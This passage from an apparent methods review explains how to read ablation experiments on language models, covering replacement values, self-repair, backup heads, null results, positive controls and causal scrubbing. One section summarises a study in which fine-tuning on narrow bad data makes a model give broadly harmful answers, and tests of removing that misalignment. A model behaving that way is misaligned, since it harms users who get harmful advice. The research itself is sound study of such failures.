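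This fault can produce false support if the deleted slice contains something important from other heads, because the researcher then attributes the damage to the wrong head. It can produce a false refutation if most of an important head's output survives, because the head then looks unimportant. Ablating random heads for comparison would not expose the problem, since the same code would ablate them wrongly too. Huang instead wrote tests that run before the experiment and check that the intervention zeroes the chosen head's numbers and no others, and that switching it off restores the original output exactly. A researcher can add such tests to the plan as a validity gate.

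### Choosing the replacement value

Zero is the simplest replacement for a component's output, but it is rarely neutral. A component may produce roughly the same large value on every prompt, and later components may rely on that value as a constant offset, as *Interpretability in the Wild* points out. Zero ablation removes this constant along with any information the component carries. According to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zeroing an irrelevant component can therefore push later, relevant components outside their normal range. The resulting drop in performance falsely supports the claim that the irrelevant component matters.

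Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another prompt. Both usually keep the network closer to its normal range than zero ablation does, but they can miss a component's role. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that they delete only the information that varies across the reference prompts. If every reference prompt repeats a name, the average still carries the signal that a name was repeated, so a head that detects repetition appears to do nothing, and a correct claim about it is refuted. *Interpretability in the Wild* avoided this error by averaging over prompts with the same grammar but three different names.

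Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these replacements on one scale. They take two prompts that differ in one property, such as a true statement and a false one. Let a be the component's value on the prompt under test, a′ its value on the partner prompt, and m the midpoint. A replacement value v then gives the dose

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the signal as it was, 0 removes it, and −1 reverses it. Suppose a component's value is 12 on the true statement and 10 on the false one. Replacing it with the average, 11, gives a dose of 0 on both. Replacing it with zero gives a dose of −11 on the true statement and 11 on the false one. Zero ablation therefore makes the signal eleven times as strong on both prompts, and reverses it on the true one, instead of removing it.

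The average over a whole data set may also differ from the midpoint of a particular pair. If the pair's two values are close together, even a small difference between the average and the midpoint becomes a large dose. With resample ablation, the dose depends on which prompt the researcher draws.

No ablation method always does the least damage. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that in networks trained to classify images, setting units to zero did less damage than setting them to their average. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also lists optimal ablation, which uses the constant that harms the model's predictions least. But as *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) notes, nearly any replacement creates a combination of activations that would almost never occur naturally. Repeating an important result with a second method is a practical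 safeguard, because damage that appears only under zero ablation supports little beyond a claim about zero ablation. Huang used only zero ablation and acknowledges that some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar activations.

### Floors and ceilings

GPT-2 small correctly completed 99.5 per cent of the copying prompts but none of the arithmetic prompts, which asked for the sum of two numbers from 1 to 20. Accuracy is a poor measure in both cases.

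If a model scores 0 per cent on arithmetic, no ablation can lower that score. With arithmetic accuracy as the control, any loss on copying would therefore look specific to copying, which produces false support. Accuracy near 100 per cent can lead to a false refutation, because a model can become much less confident in the right word and still rank it first.

Huang measured the log-probability of the right answer, which could rise or fall. It averaged −0.83 nats on copying and −7.44 on arithmetic. Removing one of the five selected heads typically lowers the probability of the right word from about 0.44 to 0.29. The right word can easily still be the model's first choice at 0.29, in which case accuracy would not change.

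However, arithmetic is not a good control task even when it is scored by log-probability. A value of −7.44 nats is a probability of about 1 in 1,700, so the model had no ability to add these numbers that an ablation could damage. A change in that probability reflects a general disturbance of the output. A task that the model performs well, but not perfectly, would have been a better comparison.

### Verdicts on Huang's heads

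Three of the five selected heads are in GPT-2 small's first layer, one is in the second and one is in the last. The table gives their effects on prompts that Huang did not use to select them. Damage is in nats, and the arithmetic row follows from Huang's other figures by subtraction.

| Measurement | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to copying, selected heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Damage to copying, random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
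| Damage to copying, other heads in the same layers | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Damage to arithmetic, selected heads | 0.273 | 0.094 |
| Copying minus arithmetic, selected heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Copying minus arithmetic, random heads | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| p-value for copying minus arithmetic | 0.078 | 0.001 |

The evidence from both models supports the claim that these heads affect copying more than random heads or their neighbours do. In GPT-2 small, removing them did more damage than removing any of the random sets or any of the 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers. The result is unlikely to depend on a lucky choice of prompts, because the ranking of all 144 heads was almost identical in the two halves of the data, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

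The claim that the effect is specific to copying is supported in DistilGPT2, with the reservation about the control task, but inconclusive in GPT-2 small. In the larger rerun, which Huang had committed to in advance, the difference between copying and arithmetic shrank from 0.139 to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). This does not refute specificity, because both estimates were positive and Huang had set no margin below which a difference would be too small to matter, but it gives little reason to expect a substantial difference. In the original run, arithmetic was damaged about two-thirds as much as copying, much as removing Quirke's first-layer heads harmed several tasks.

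A stronger claim would be that the heads perform induction, meaning that they find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. Huang does not make this claim, and the experiment does not test it in either model. Removal shows that the model depends on the heads, but not how they select the word. A test of induction would have to examine what the heads attend to, or patch their activations to see whether the model copies a different word.

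Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, pair removal with a test that mere disruption is unlikely to pass. They gave Pythia-410M long sequences of the letters B and C and measured how the number of Bs changed the model's preference between two answer words. They zeroed some heads to see how much of this effect disappeared. They also replaced the heads' outputs with averages from sequences with a different number of Bs, to see whether the preference moved to match. If Δ is the original effect, Δ′ is what remains after zeroing and Γ is the change that patching causes, then

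removal = 1 − |Δ′| / |Δ|

recovery = 1 − |Δ − Γ| / |Δ|

A score of 1 is perfect on either measure, and overshooting lowers the recovery score. With all the Bs at the front, a single head scored 0.906 on removal and 0.974 on recovery. With all the Cs at the front, even 12 heads reached only 0.655 and 0.759. Li and colleagues applied the same approach to ordinary language. They selected eight heads using letter sequences, then removed them while the model judged which of two statements had more reports supporting it. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points, while removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8. This supports the claim that the heads matter for both tasks.

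### How later components hide the damage

In self-repair, later components change their output in a way that partly offsets an ablation. To measure it, researchers use logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the right word. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when the researcher ablates the head and lets the rest of the network respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

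self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The ablation alone therefore shows less than half of the head's contribution.

The best-known case is the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small. *Interpretability in the Wild* removed all the Name Mover Heads at once, and the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names shrank by just 5 per cent. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the removal with its own prompts, and the gap fell from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11 per cent, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this rise was compensating for the removal, Gong and colleagues removed the Name Movers again while holding the backup heads at their original outputs. The gap fell by a further 0.57.

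*Interpretability in the Wild* suggested that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause. They ran the model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a player plays, and replaced the output of entire layers with values from other prompts. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Some of this came from another attention layer contributing more, which they named the Hydra effect. The rest came from late MLPs that normally lower the score of the model's top-ranked word and lowered it less after the replacement. They warn against treating a component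 as unimportant just because its ablation has little effect.

Rushing and Nanda extended the study of self-repair to single heads, ordinary text and several model families. They found that self-repair was common in later layers but incomplete. For the same head, it varied widely from one token to the next, and it sometimes overshot, so that removing a useful head improved the prediction.

Part of the effect is simple arithmetic. Before a transformer computes its logits, a normalisation step divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. If S and S′ are the sizes before and after the ablation, then

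change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5, or −0.21, instead of −0.5. The 2 per cent change in size offsets more than half of the expected drop, although no other component changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as a rough indication.

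The replacement value also affects how often normalisation amplifies the remaining logits. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, this happened in 91 per cent of cases with resampling, 99 per cent with the mean and 100 per cent with zero. For another head in that model, zero ablation could raise the logit of the right word even where the head had been adding to it. Researchers can prevent this by holding normalisation at its original value during ablation.

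Some of the repair also comes from heads that normally work against the right answer. When the Name Movers are removed from GPT-2 small, two such heads lower the right name's score less than before, and *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the repair to them. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) breaks down the repair in the larger GPT-2 XL after ten heads are removed. Of the 0.97 logits of repair, 0.51 came from heads and MLPs outside the suppressing group, and the rest came from weaker suppression and from normalisation.

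### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues argue that "self-repair" is a misleading name because nothing in the network switches on after an ablation. In their account, some units work against the signal all the time, and when the signal disappears they have less to counteract. Deleting a component cannot distinguish this from a dormant backup, because it only compares the signal at full strength with a single altered state. They therefore varied the dose λ. A unit that switches on should stay flat until the signal is weak enough and then rise. A standing counterweight should follow a straight line:

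contribution = c + γλ

Here c and γ are constants for each unit, and a negative γ means that the unit contributes more to the answer as the signal weakens.

They tested this on true and false statements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half the effect on the answer. Of the 81 later units they examined, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at doses of 0.5 and −0.5, with an R-squared of 0.65 to 0.91.

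These results favour a gradual response over a switch, at least on this task. They don't rule out backups, because a backup that contributes steadily more as the signal fades would also have a negative slope. Ahmad and colleagues accept that another smooth curve might fit as well as a line. Most of their evidence comes from one type of question at one position in the prompt, but they also fitted the line to ten heads in the name-completion circuit. Seven of those heads followed it, all with negative slopes.

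The disagreement matters for explaining the network, but much less for the verdict on an ablation, because on both accounts the component was contributing more than a small drop after its removal suggests.

### Two components that can replace each other

Redundancy can hide a component completely. Suppose that a model completes a name correctly if either component A or component B finds the name, and a researcher tests every combination on 400 prompts:

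| Removed | Right answers | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 | – |
| A | 400 | 0 points |
| B | 400 | 0 points |
| A and B | 0 | 100 points |

The part of the joint effect that the single ablations miss is the interaction:

interaction = drop(A and B) − drop(A) − drop(B) = 100 − 0 − 0 = 100 points

With a margin of 5 points, the data refute the claim that removing A alone lowers accuracy, and the same claim about B. Both verdicts are right, but it would be wrong to infer that neither component helps to complete names, because together they account for every correct answer.

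The table would look the same if B did nothing until A failed. Recording B's output in the intact model would show whether B is normally active, but not whether an inactive B is a backup. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component on every measurement of it in the intact model, including its activation and the effect of ablating it alone. The two differ only after the researcher removes A.

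Conditional co-ablation is a method for finding backup components. The researcher removes the known components, ablates each remaining one in turn, and ranks them by how much their effect has grown. For the Name Movers in GPT-2 small, the ranking identified the eight known backup heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ordinary single ablations. Removing the Name Movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

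The growth depended on which heads were missing. When Gong and colleagues removed 16 other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at a similar depth, the AUC fell to 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. Evidence for the method as a general detector is much weaker. The ranking agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 tests involving four kinds of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123 (interval 0.047 to 0.201).

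Joint ablation can also produce false support, because removing more of a network disrupts it more. A researcher needs to check that the pair's interaction is larger than those of other pairs from the same layers. Searching every combination is rarely practical. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three, and even if removing any pair caused no damage, a third component could still be compensating for both.

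### From outcome to verdict

The verdicts below concern only the effect of removing a component, because an ablation alone does not show how the component works. Except in the first row, they hold only if the code removed what it was meant to remove. "Clear" means that the whole interval lies above the margin on prompts that were not used to select the component.

| Outcome | Permitted verdict | What remains open |
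|---|---|---|
| The code removed something other than the named component | Inconclusive | Everything about the component |
| No drop in accuracy that was already at 0 per cent | Inconclusive | Whether a measure with room to fall would show damage |
| No drop in accuracy that was near 100 per cent | Refuted for accuracy only | Whether the model became less confident |
| Clear damage with zero ablation, none with the mean or another prompt's value | Supported for zero ablation only | Whether the damage came from unfamiliar activations or from losing a constant signal |
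| Clear damage, but no more than matched components cause | Supported that removal does damage; refuted that it does more than the controls, if the whole interval for the excess lies below the margin | Whether the component has any distinctive role |
| Clear damage, and clearly more than matched components cause | Supported that this component matters more than the controls | Whether the damage is specific to the task |
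| Clear damage that also clearly exceeds the damage to a suitable control task | Supported that the effect is specific compared with that task | How the component produces the behaviour |
| Interval on both sides of the margin | Inconclusive | Whether the effect is large enough to matter |
| Whole interval below the margin after a single removal | Refuted that removing it alone does enough damage to matter | Whether other components compensated |
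| Negligible damage from each removal, clear joint damage beyond that of matched pairs | Refuted for each alone, supported for the two together | Whether both are normally active or one is a backup |
| Performance clearly improves | Refuted that removal does damage | Whether the component opposed the answer or the repair overshot |

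## When a null result refutes a claim

The sentence "removing head N did not hurt the model" can describe four different results. Suppose the researcher had claimed that removal lowers accuracy by at least 5 percentage points:

| Result | Example | Verdict | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect in the wrong direction | The interval for the drop runs from −12 to −6 points, so accuracy rose | Refuted | Find out why removal helps |
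| Effect below the margin | −1 to 3 points | Refuted | Narrow the claim or give it up |
| Interval too wide | −5 to 17 points | Inconclusive | Run more prompts |
| Test that could not have worked | The code removed something other than head N | Inconclusive | Repair the test |

The interval is enough to distinguish the first three results, but it cannot be used to detect a broken test. If the code fails to remove anything, the interval runs from 0 to 0, which looks like the strongest possible refutation.

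### Effects in the wrong direction

Xu's experiment on OLMoE-1B-7B produced an effect in the wrong direction. In a mixture-of-experts model like this one, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Xu sorted 2,000 pieces of text by which experts the model used. In one group of 637, 22 heads tended to focus their attention on the same examples. If they formed a circuit for that kind of text, removing them should have raised the model's prediction loss there. The table shows what happened to the loss, in nats:

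| Examples | 22 candidate heads removed | 22 random heads removed, average |
|---|---|---|
| The group where Xu found the heads (637) | −0.647 | −0.075 |
| All other examples (1,363) | −1.245 | −0.198 |

The loss fell in every group. The probability of the right token typically almost doubled in the first group and more than tripled in the rest. These results refute the claim that zeroing the heads damages prediction on this text. Xu gives no interval based on the spread among examples, but changes this large over hundreds of examples are unlikely to be due to chance.

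Another of Xu's measures seems to conflict with this. In the first group, the logit of the right token fell by 1.52, which Xu lists as another effect in the wrong direction. But under Xu's own criteria, removing a circuit should lower the logit. The loss could still improve because a token's probability depends on its logit relative to all the others, which must have fallen further. The loss is therefore the better guide here, although Xu generally recommends the logit as the main indicator. Judged by the logit alone, this result would have counted in favour of the circuit.

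In Pythia 1B, Xu found that removing the heads that eventually attend to the first token caused no clear damage after 256 training steps, but caused clear damage after 1,000. The refutation covers only zero ablation at one point in training. Removing random heads also improved the loss, and Xu acknowledges that a gentler replacement might give a different result.

### Effects too small to matter

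*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* tested whether language models can detect that someone has altered their activations. Each pair of trials included one run with an altered activation and one unaltered sham run, and the model had to answer after each whether its computation had changed. The score, AUROC (also called AUC), measures how well the answers separate altered runs from sham runs, and guessing gives 0.5.

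Over 11,216 pairs, the AUROC was about 0.5007. A second measure, d′, on which 0 means guessing, was estimated at 0.0039, with an interval of 0.0017 to 0.0062. This interval excludes 0, so a test against 0 would have supported the claim that the models can detect the alterations, although their advantage over guessing is less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The paper asks how large the advantage could be. It does not fix a margin, but reports the smallest one for which an equivalence test would pass:

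tightest margin = (AUROC − 0.5) + z × SE

At the 5 per cent level (z = 1.645), this is about 0.11 percentage points. At the much stricter 0.01 per cent level, it is still below 0.15 points. A margin of 0.10 points would have been too small (p = 0.081).

This method lets readers apply their own margin and avoids the suspicion that the author chose a generous one. But every data set has a tightest margin, so a verdict also requires deciding how large an effect would matter. If the tightest margin had been 4 points, an author could have decided afterwards that only 5 points matter. Here the choice makes no difference, because an advantage of 0.15 points would be useless for monitoring a model. In a closer case, a researcher should fix a margin for the verdict and report the tightest one as well.

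The tight bound applies only to the two models that supplied those pairs, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. A smaller comparison covered all eight models in the study but used only 508 pairs in total. In that comparison, Gemma-2-9B had a d′ of 0.531 on 88 pairs, and adding six pairs lowered Mistral's d′ from 0.538 to 0.370. These estimates are too unstable to refute a claim about any single model.

The bound also depends on the study's decision to drop pairs with unreadable answers. Counting an unreadable answer as no sign of detection would have moved the pooled d′ from 0.0039 to −0.1217. The result therefore doesn't firmly establish that detection was at chance, but the claim that these two models can usefully report the alterations fails either way, because the alternative estimate is negative.

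### Intervals too wide to decide

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied why training a model on narrow bad data, such as reckless medical advice, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated topics. Part of the study asked whether a researcher can remove this broad misalignment from a trained model, Qwen2.5-14B, without also removing its ability to portray a bad character. Nadaf deleted a component that might carry the misalignment and calculated

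selectivity = drop in broad misalignment − drop in ability to portray a bad character

in standardised units. A useful defence needs a clearly positive value. The estimate was −0.23, with an interval that included zero.

The verdict depends on what counts as one observation. When Nadaf treated every probe (a single test item) as independent, the interval lay inside an equivalence band fixed in advance, so the two drops were practically equal. The estimate was −0.30 and the interval extended beyond the band when probes that share a prompt were grouped into clusters. Nadaf had made the cluster the unit of inference for the whole study, so the verdict rests on the clustered analysis, which is inconclusive about whether the drops are practically equal.

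Clustering widens an interval because related observations partly repeat each other. If n observations come in clusters of m, and observations in a cluster have a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose the 400 prompts in the negligible data set for head N came from 50 sentence templates, each with eight sets of names, and that results from the same template had a correlation of 0.6. The 400 prompts would then be worth about 77. The interval for the drop in accuracy would widen from −1 to 3 points to about −3.5 to 5.5, which includes the 5-point margin, so the verdict would change from refuted to inconclusive.

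Nadaf tests for a difference in either direction, but only positive selectivity would help a defence. Since the estimate is negative, the interval probably extends past the negative edge of the equivalence band. If its upper end is below the positive edge, the data refute useful selectivity even though they do not show that the two drops are equal. A one-sided margin would have suited the practical question better.

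Nadaf had planned to build a further defence only if this test came out positive, so did not build it. That was a reasonable way to save effort, but the idea remains untested. In the text, Nadaf correctly describes the result as a failure to reject, with no bound, but writes in the summary table that the method "fails".

### Tests that could not have worked

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tested whether a model's activations contain the option it is about to reject. Sion gave Gemma-4-31B text descriptions of small maps in which two actions, A and B, led along separate paths to different rewards, and the model had to choose the better action. A probe then received the activation from just before the answer and had to pick out a state on the rejected path from six labels. It scored only if it was right on two versions of a map with different rejected paths. Independent guesses would succeed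 in 1 of 36 pairs, or 2.8 per cent.

The registered rule required the probe to beat four baselines on new maps. The probe succeeded on 2.0 per cent of 293 pairs. One baseline, which used a few features of the text and the model's choice but no activations, succeeded on 19.5 per cent. The interval for the probe's success rate minus the baseline's ran from −22.0 to −12.9 points, so the data refute the claim that this probe does better than that baseline.

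These results don't show whether the activations contain the rejected path. In a later check, Sion gave the same kind of probe an easier task: identifying states on the chosen path that the prompt itself named. It did little better than guessing. The probe compared the activation with fixed, out-of-context representations of arbitrary labels and could not reliably match the two. A simpler probe could read the model's choice from the activations with 97 to 100 per cent accuracy at the layers tested, so the activations did not lack information. The verdict on the claim about the model is therefore inconclusive, and a larger sample would not have helped.

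Sion then used representations of the labels taken from the prompt, and the success rate rose to about 69 per cent. This result was also hard to interpret, because each map had only two states at the relevant depth and a probe that recognised the chosen one could get the other by elimination. A control that did this succeeded 81.8 per cent of the time.

### Positive controls

A positive control could have exposed the problem before Sion used up the registered test data. A positive control is a case where the effect is known to exist, and the researcher runs the same test on it. If the test doesn't detect the effect there, a null result elsewhere is little evidence that the effect is absent.

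Uyar, in *What Survives Control Calibration?*, applied this check to a rule for accepting explanations of neural networks. The rule scores an explanation by its description length, the number of bits needed to state it and to correct its errors. It accepts the explanation only if:

- the total is within 0.01 bits per example of the best explanation found
- it predicts new interventions better than false explanations of similar complexity
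- it keeps that advantage on a different kind of data without refitting

Uyar tried 120 candidate explanations for each of three systems: an artificial system with a known algorithm, a small transformer trained to complete names, and GPT-2 small. The rule accepted none of them. These rejections don't refute the candidates, because the rule also rejected the correct explanation of the artificial system when Uyar tested it directly. The correct explanation's advantage over the standard set by the false explanations was exactly 0 on both kinds of data, and the rule requires more than 0.

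Uyar found another fault that would have blocked every candidate, whether it was right or wrong. In each system, only one explanation was close enough to the best score to meet the first condition. That explanation could not be accepted either, because there were too few false explanations at its level of complexity for comparison.

How much a rejection counts against a claim depends on two probabilities. Let s be the chance that the test accepts a true claim and f the chance that it accepts a false one. Then

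odds after rejection = odds before × (1 − s) / (1 − f)

With s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, a rejection reduces the odds that the claim is true to about a tenth of what they were. With s = 0.4 and the same f, the odds fall by only about a third. A test that rejects everything has s = 0 and f = 0, so a rejection leaves the odds unchanged. Uyar's rule rejects everything in these three systems, so its rejections refute none of the explanations.

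The underlying scores do contain a hint. In the two transformers, the nearest candidates that the rule could compare with false explanations scored worse than the false ones, whereas the correct explanation of the artificial system at least tied with them. But a researcher would need to compare these results with the score of a correct explanation of GPT-2 small, which nobody knows. Uyar presents the study as showing a failure of this rule, not of the explanations, and recommends that future work test a planted answer directly.

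A positive control that passes can make a null result much more convincing. Nadaf looked for directions along which the model's behaviour could change with almost no increase in loss. Such directions might explain why misalignment spreads so easily. The method estimates an exponent that is 2 for an ordinary direction and higher for an unusually flat one. It correctly returned 4.00 on an artificial flat direction, and it returned 2.001 on the directions linked to misalignment. Since the method can detect a flat direction, its failure to find one here is evidence against that explanation.

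*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* has two positive controls. The first is a version of Qwen trained to report altered activations. It correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs on new directions, so the scoring works when a model gives the right answers. The second is a probe that detected the alteration from the ordinary models' activations with 95.8 per cent accuracy in Qwen and 75.0 per cent in Mistral, so the activations contained information about the alteration for the models to report.

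However, both effects are far larger than the ones the study rules out. Detecting the advantage of a model that gets every answer right does not show that the same procedure would detect a slight advantage. A researcher could test this by mixing the two models' answers. If the ordinary model always answers that nothing changed, taking 2 per cent of the pairs from the trained model should raise the AUROC to about 0.51, and the analysis should recover that figure.

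In a later stage, Sion decided in advance that the positive control would require the probe to identify a state on the chosen path, out of twelve labels, at least 80 per cent of the time. The probe's accuracy was only 39.9 per cent, so Sion classed a near-chance result for the rejected path as inconclusive. With more training data and a different layer, accuracy on the control rose to 88.6 per cent on new maps. The probe also passed a second control by identifying, with 75.6 per cent accuracy, how the chosen path continued. On the rejected path, where guessing gives 50 per cent, it scored 52.1 per cent, with an interval from 48.0 to 55.7.

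### Whether a failed test can ever refute

Even with a working probe, Sion concluded only that the probe had not detected the rejected path. One of Sion's principles is that a failed detection shows a limit on what a particular instrument could find in a particular population, but does not show that the model lacks the information. Eftekharizadeh follows the same policy in using the label "not established". On this view, a successful test can support a claim, but a failed test of one pathway cannot refute it.

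One good example proves a claim that some pathway exists, but a failure rules out only the pathway tested. Nadaf's results suggest that the choice of pathway matters. Nadaf blocked the same set of directions in two ways while training a model on bad advice. Blocking them in the weight updates left the rate of misaligned answers at 26.6 per cent, compared with 26.7 per cent without the block. Blocking them in the activations reduced the rate from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. The comparison is not exact, because the two experiments trained different parts of the network. But a researcher who had run only the first could easily have concluded that these directions were irrelevant.

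In the introspection study, Qwen almost always answered that nothing had changed, so its answers carried practically no information about the alteration. But its confidence in those answers was lower after an alteration, and separated altered runs from sham runs with an AUROC of 0.647. The data refute a claim that the model's yes-or-no answers reveal the alteration, but not a claim that its output as a whole does.

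The objection to asymmetric verdicts is that they make it impossible to refute a claim that a pathway exists somewhere. Its defenders can move to another layer after every null result, so only the successes count. Suppose no pathway exists and a researcher tests 20 sites, each with a 2.5 per cent chance of false support. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false success is about 40 per cent. With one false success, the researcher would report one supported claim and 19 that were "not established". Sion accepts part of this objection and writes that a null result from a sensitive enough test must be allowed to count against a specific hypothesis.

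Failures can count against a broad claim if the researcher lists the possible pathways first. Suppose exactly one of k equally likely sites carries the information if the claim is true. Tests at m of them all fail, each test has a chance s of detecting the right site, and false detections are negligible. Then

odds after the failures = odds before × (1 − s × m/k)

If a network has 12 layers and each test detects a real effect 90 per cent of the time, null results at nine layers lower the probability of a claim from 50 per cent to about 25 per cent, and null results at all 12 lower it to about 9 per cent. The list of sites has to include those that nobody managed to test. Uyar could not evaluate 28 of the 120 explanations for GPT-2 small, and treats those gaps as a limit on the study's conclusions.

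A researcher can sometimes test every pathway at once by measuring where they all end. If information about an altered activation reached Qwen's yes-or-no answer by any route, the answers would differ between altered and sham runs. Finding no difference would not refute the claim that the information exists somewhere inside the model, because it could be there without affecting the answer.

The most practical solution is to narrow the claim until it has a failure condition. Sion's final result shows how:

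| Claim | What would refute it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma represents the rejected path somewhere | No single probe result | Inconclusive |
| This probe can read the rejected path from the chosen layer, just before the answer, with at least 60% accuracy | An interval wholly below 60%, with the positive controls passed | Refuted |
| The same, with at least 55% accuracy | An interval wholly below 55%, with the positive controls passed | Inconclusive |

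Sion did not set either margin, so the last two verdicts illustrate the rule and are not registered results. They also apply only to maps in which the label representations could not reveal the answer. With the text in a different order, the label representations could differ between the two versions, and the probe's accuracy was 70.3 per cent.

The asymmetric position is therefore right about the first claim in the table, but not about the others. A researcher should report both that the narrow claim is refuted and that the broad one is not established, because using only the weaker label hides information. In Eftekharizadeh's experiments on self-explanation, for example, the intervals were narrow enough to refute the claim that erasing the cue direction has at least 1 per cent of the effect of changing the cue.

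Narrowing a claim also changes which experiments are worth running. Sion decided against a final test on about 600 new families of maps because it would have had only a 35 per cent chance of detecting the advantage seen so far, about 2 points over guessing. But by the same figures, the test would have had roughly a two-in-three chance of ruling out an advantage of 5 points or more if the true advantage was about 2 points, and a better than 95 per cent chance if there was none.

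## Testing whole circuits, and how analysts' choices change the verdict

A claim about a whole circuit combines many narrow claims about which components take part, what each does, and how little the rest of the network matters. The most-tested example is the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small. Researchers call its task indirect object identification, because the missing name is the person who receives something. *Interpretability in the Wild* identifies 26 heads in the circuit. Duplicate Token Heads detect the repeated name, other heads steer the Name Movers' attention away from it, and four more classes, such as the backup heads, play supporting roles. The intact model gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on 99.3 per cent of prompts, and the average difference across all prompts is 3.56.

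The paper sets three criteria for a circuit. It should perform the task as well as the model (faithfulness), leave out nothing that the model uses for the task (completeness) and contain nothing irrelevant (minimality). To measure faithfulness, the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and calculates

faithfulness = 100 × average logit gap of the circuit / average logit gap of the model

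The circuit's score of 87 per cent is for its 26 heads together with every MLP, because the paper left the MLPs intact. If all the MLPs after the first layer are removed, the model cannot do the task.

### Causal scrubbing

A faithfulness score shows whether the chosen heads are enough, but not whether each does the job the researcher assigns it. Redwood Research's 2022 method, *Causal Scrubbing*, also tests those jobs. The researcher draws one diagram of the network's computation and a simpler one of the proposed explanation, and states which parts correspond. The explanation implies that many activations are interchangeable, and the method swaps them all at once.

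Suppose a small network receives three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two answers, and part C is irrelevant. One round of scrubbing works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7).
2. D should only register that at least one of the first two numbers exceeds 3, so replace the reference with any other input for which that is true, such as (8, 0, 4).
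3. For A, draw an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number exceeds 3, such as (5, 1, 9). For B, separately draw one that agrees on the second number, such as (2, 3, 6).
4. A and B should each ignore the other two numbers, so take those from random inputs. Run C on a random input too.
5. Compute the output from this mixture, and repeat with many reference inputs.

If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before. The score is the share of performance recovered. A score of 100 per cent means the loss matches the intact model's, and in the first study below, 0 per cent means it matches the loss with shuffled labels.

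Redwood Research tested an explanation of a small transformer that decides whether brackets are balanced. One version specified how some of the attention heads worked and recovered 88 per cent. Another specified how a different head worked and recovered 84 per cent. A version that combined the two specifications recovered 72 per cent. The team's first explanation of how a two-layer model continues repeated text recovered only 35 per cent, but a revised version that allowed information to flow along more paths recovered 86 per cent.

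More specific explanations permit more swaps and so tend to score lower. A hypothesis that everything matters permits no swaps and scores 100 per cent, so a high score means little unless the reader also knows how specific the explanation is. The method also has no pass mark, so a researcher who wants a verdict has to set a margin in advance. A member of the team later wrote that he had thought he knew how to interpret the scores but was "actually pretty confused about this".

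Variengien, who co-wrote the circuit paper, scrubbed the name-completion circuit. When he restricted only the attention heads to the proposed paths, the model kept 50 per cent of its logit gap on average. When he also restricted where some of the heads could get their information, it kept 22 per cent. The standard deviations were 57 and 64 percentage points. If his sample of 100 consisted of independent prompts, the 95 per cent intervals for the averages are about 39 to 61 per cent and 9 to 35 per cent. Both would refute a claim that these paths carry at least 80 per cent of the effect.

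Variengien gives two reasons for the difference from 87 per cent. Replacing activations with those from other prompts does more damage here than replacing them with averages, and scrubbing cuts paths that the original test left open. In the original test, a Name Mover could still receive a correct signal from an earlier head through a connection outside the circuit. He concludes that the circuit is probably one of the best small sets of paths for this task, but that many other paths matter too.

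Scrubbing can also pass a false explanation. If two features always occur together in the data, scrubbing cannot distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. If an explanation ignores components that push the model away from the right answer, scrubbing disables them, which may inflate the recovered performance.

### Equivalence, independence and minimality

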